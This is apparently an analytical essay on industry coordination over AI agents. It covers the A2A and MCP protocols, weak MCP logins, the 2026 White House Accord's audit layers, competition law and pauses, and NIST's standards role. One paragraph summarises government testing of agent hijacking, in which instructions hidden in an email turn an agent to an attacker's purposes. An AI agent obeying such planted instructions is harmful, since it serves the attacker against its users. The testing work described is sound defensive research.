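Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let AI agents from different companies give each other tasks. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and how to log in. A travel agent from one company can read the card of another company's hotel agent, send it a request to book a room, and receive updates until the booking is complete.

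OpenAI adopted MCP, its rival Anthropic's protocol, four months after the launch, and Google announced support a month later. By December 2025 Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. IBM merged its competing agent protocol into Google's A2A. Anthropic and Google handed control of their protocols to bodies under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that manages shared software. That made the protocols safer for rivals to adopt, because the original owner could no longer change the rules to suit itself.

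MCP was useful to its first users before anyone else adopted it. Anthropic supplied servers for services such as Google Drive and GitHub, so programmers could connect them to Claude from the first day. When OpenAI joined, its customers could use servers that others had already written. The first buyer of a DSRC radio, by contrast, had almost nothing to connect to. Supporting MCP also takes only software, so a company that chooses the wrong protocol can add another in an update.

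Security features spread more slowly than the functions did. At launch, MCP had no standard way to log in to a server over the internet. Its maintainers added one in March 2025, based on the widely used web standard OAuth, but left it optional.

That October, the security company Astrix examined about 5,200 open-source MCP servers. About 88 per cent needed credentials, but only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. More than half relied on long-lived keys, which a thief could keep using. Another security company, Knostic, had found 1,862 servers reachable from the internet that July. It checked 119 by hand and could see the list of tools on every one without logging in.

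Both companies sell security products, the figures are more than a year old, and collections of open-source software include many abandoned hobby projects. Even so, the gap is large, and network effects are not the main cause, since a proper login protects a server's owner whatever other owners do. Many people seem to have installed the features they wanted and put off security.

Identity features will probably spread even more slowly, because they need other organisations to take part. A2A lets a company sign its agent's card so others can check who published it, but the signature is optional. A company that signs its cards gains little until other companies' agents refuse unsigned ones.

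Web encryption is a more hopeful precedent. In 2015 fewer than half of the pages loaded in Google's Chrome browser used HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP. By 2020 about nine in ten did. A nonprofit had begun giving away the certificates sites needed, and from 2018 Chrome labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". No law required the change, but site owners didn't want visitors to see the warning.

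The makers of a few popular AI apps could put similar pressure on MCP server owners by blocking connections to servers that don't require a proper login. Their apps would lose some tools at first, and a competing app that still connected to every server might win some of their customers. But this should be easier to arrange than V2V was, because a handful of app makers could do it without first persuading thousands of server owners.

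### What the White House Accord commits companies to

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. An executive order now requires federal agencies to use that name, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

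Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits":

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
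- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of them.

The accord is not legally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also write the standards, at regular meetings, and the reported terms include no penalty for a company that violates the accord.

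On 3 December, the companies agreed to dates for some of the commitments. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

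The White House called these "minimum internal standards" in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The phrase could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate one for each. If each company sets its own, an auditor can confirm that the company follows its rules, but customers can't tell whether those rules are as strict as a rival's. The auditors will also start work up to a month before the standards are due, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

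The reported text of the accord requires companies to fix the problems that auditors find, but lets each company decide whether to hold back a model until it has done so. Companies this large can easily afford an auditor, but delaying a profitable model by several months is expensive.

Supporters see the modest terms as necessary to get everyone to sign. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg calls the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to". According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has argued for slowing the development of the most capable models, also called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

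In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to promise measures such as outside testing and protecting their models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded sixteen companies on what they had disclosed. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and OpenAI did best with 83 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good protection and sensibly kept it private, but rivals get little reassurance from a promise that outsiders can't check.

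The new accord improves on this by bringing in auditors. It may also gain some legal force indirectly, because American law forbids companies to deceive their customers. A company could face a deception case if it announced an audit it had never commissioned, but it would be much harder to punish for missing a meeting it had only said it aimed to hold.

### Anthropic's experience of going first

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead.

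This fits the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier testing example, where a company that tests alone does worse than one that skips testing. But companies give self-serving explanations for dropping promises. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited the decision when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement's complaint was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, which would make competition partly an excuse for the decision.

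Anthropic had some influence by publishing a safety framework first. OpenAI published its own within months, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. But in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Companies were much more willing to publish frameworks than to accept a duty to stop.

A company could instead promise to pause only if its main rivals did too, so that it would not fall behind them. But such a promise looks more like the kind of agreement that competition law forbids.

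### The competition-law dispute

America's main competition law, the Sherman Act, bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who lose money because of such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. American courts usually want evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar statements by executives, so the claim may well fail. The threat of such suits could still discourage companies from discussing a pause.

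Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law for talks about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety work didn't have to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the subject in *AI & Antitrust*. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The car industry shows why an antitrust exemption could be dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to avoid competing to install them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI companies could similarly agree not to test any model for more than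 two weeks, and present the limit as a safety standard.

But competition law can also deter useful agreements. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW after they agreed with California to cut emissions by more than federal rules would soon require. It dropped the case five months later. A company that saw this might reasonably ask for legal protection before making a similar commitment.

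How much protection from competition law companies need depends on what they want to agree on. A common format for agent IDs lets more products work together, which competition law generally favours. Sharing information about security flaws is also fairly safe. In 2014 the American competition authorities issued guidance saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. Congress added an exemption the next year, which suggests the guidance had not removed all the worry.

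An agreement to delay new models is much riskier, because it deprives customers of products they could otherwise have bought. A good motive might not protect the firms. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. A president's approval does not provide immunity either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies could not defend price-fixing by showing that officials knew of it and tacitly approved.

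Guidance is therefore probably enough for shared formats and incident reports. It would not be enough for a joint pause, because regulators can promise not to sue but can't stop customers from suing. To pause together, companies would need an exemption or a law requiring the pause. An exemption would let them choose the terms themselves, which carries the risk illustrated by the diesel case.

### Government as a convener

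The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can bring rival firms together without ordering them to do anything. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models and works with their developers. In February 2026, CAISI launched an initiative on AI agents to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on security and identity. The same month, another NIST centre proposed a project to show how organisations could identify agents and control what they do, using existing standards such as OAuth and MCP.

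NIST also published draft guidance on evaluating language models in January 2026. An earlier experiment shows why companies need common tests. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for the attacker. CAISI's predecessor tested an agent that used one of Anthropic's models. The strongest existing attack worked 11 per cent of the time, while the strongest of the new attacks, developed with British government testers, worked 81 per cent of the time. Two companies with equally vulnerable agents could therefore report very different results by choosing different attacks.

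In *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024), Kristina Fort argues that government testing bodies should help develop international standards. They have technical staff, contacts across the industry and a mandate to work with other countries, and government backing gives them authority that companies lack. Fort suggests that they could work on standards with allied governments, with China, and through wider international bodies at the same time.

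Such a body is vulnerable because a government can change its purpose. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when a new administration renamed it and gave it a mission closer to promoting American industry. It continued to test models, so the change was much milder than the reversal over the 5.9 GHz band. But a company that spends several years helping to write a standard can't be sure the next administration will still want it.

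In 2022, two Washington think tanks held five workshop sessions on lessons from other industries for experts from companies, universities and governments. *Repurposing the Wheel*, the report on the workshops (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), gives two reasons why AI standards have been slow to appear. People don't agree on what counts as AI, and the technology changes so fast that a standard for one design may soon be useless.

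The workshops also showed that mandatory rules can be very slow to make. A new American workplace safety rule goes through seven stages and can take 10 to 12 years. On that timetable, a rule for AI agents started in 2026 would arrive in 2036 at the earliest. This is a good reason to start with voluntary standards, though Congress can move much faster, as it did after the Los Angeles train crash.

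CSET, a think tank, wants the government to study how to choose the bodies that would accredit certifiers, so that certifiers all assess AI standards consistently. This recommendation applies directly to the White House Accord because, without something similar, six companies could hire six auditors with different criteria for a satisfactory result, and a company could pick the most lenient.

The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. It can't fine them, but banks elsewhere become more cautious about dealing with them, so being on a list costs a country money. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the G7 countries discuss an equivalent for AI. A public list of developers that failed a common audit could work the same way if large customers and insurers took it into account.

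The organisers chose industries where standards were already well established, such as banking, medical devices and green building, a criterion that would have excluded DSRC. They were therefore more likely to find practices that accompany success than reasons why some standards never spread.

### What carmakers lacked, and what a threat of regulation adds

Carmakers didn't install vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication even though they met to discuss it for years and had government help, so a lack of meetings can't explain the failure. Agent protocols had several advantages over V2V that costly safety testing mostly lacks.

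| | V2V radios | Agent protocols | Longer safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the first company | Almost none | Immediate | Small, and shared with the public |
| Main cost | About $300 per car | Some programming | Possibly months of delay |
| Time to reach most users | More than a decade | Days or weeks | Depends on the next release |
| Whether rivals can check | Yes, by receiving the signal | Yes, by connecting | Only with access to the company |

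The threat of regulation can give companies some of the financial incentive to test that they otherwise lack. Suppose careful testing costs a company $100 million a year, and a law would cost it $400 million because officials would write clumsier rules. If skipping the tests raises the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, the company saves $100 million and adds $40 million in expected costs, so it skips them. At 40 points, the added expected cost is $160 million, so the company tests. The break-even point is 25 points.

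The threat of a law can push companies to test early only if doing so could affect whether the law passes. It also matters how many companies must break their promises before Congress acts. If it would take three of the six, the first to do so might think it was taking little risk.

The carmakers' promise to fit emergency braking met these conditions. NHTSA already had the power to require the equipment, and it published each company's progress, so the public could see which ones fell behind. The equipment also helped sell cars, which makes it hard to tell how much the threat of a mandate contributed. Still, a threat can evidently prompt an offer, since carmakers proposed to build five million V2X devices only when they were about to lose spectrum.

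AI companies face only a weak threat of federal action. The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but only "over time", and Trump has resisted calls for new rules. A White House task force follows up on the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but that warning does not specify a penalty.

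European marking rules show that a firmer legal threat can push companies to commit to safeguards. Few companies watermarked text while it was optional, but more than a hundred organisations signed the EU's voluntary marking code after the law set a deadline.

Congress could give the accord similar backing without writing detailed rules. It could pass a law that requires the four layers of controls but takes effect only if, say, two of the six companies miss a deadline or fail an independent audit. Each company would then have a reason to keep its promise and press the others to do the same. But Congress would have to define a failed audit, which the companies' standards may not do, and the law would have to cover developers that never signed the accord.
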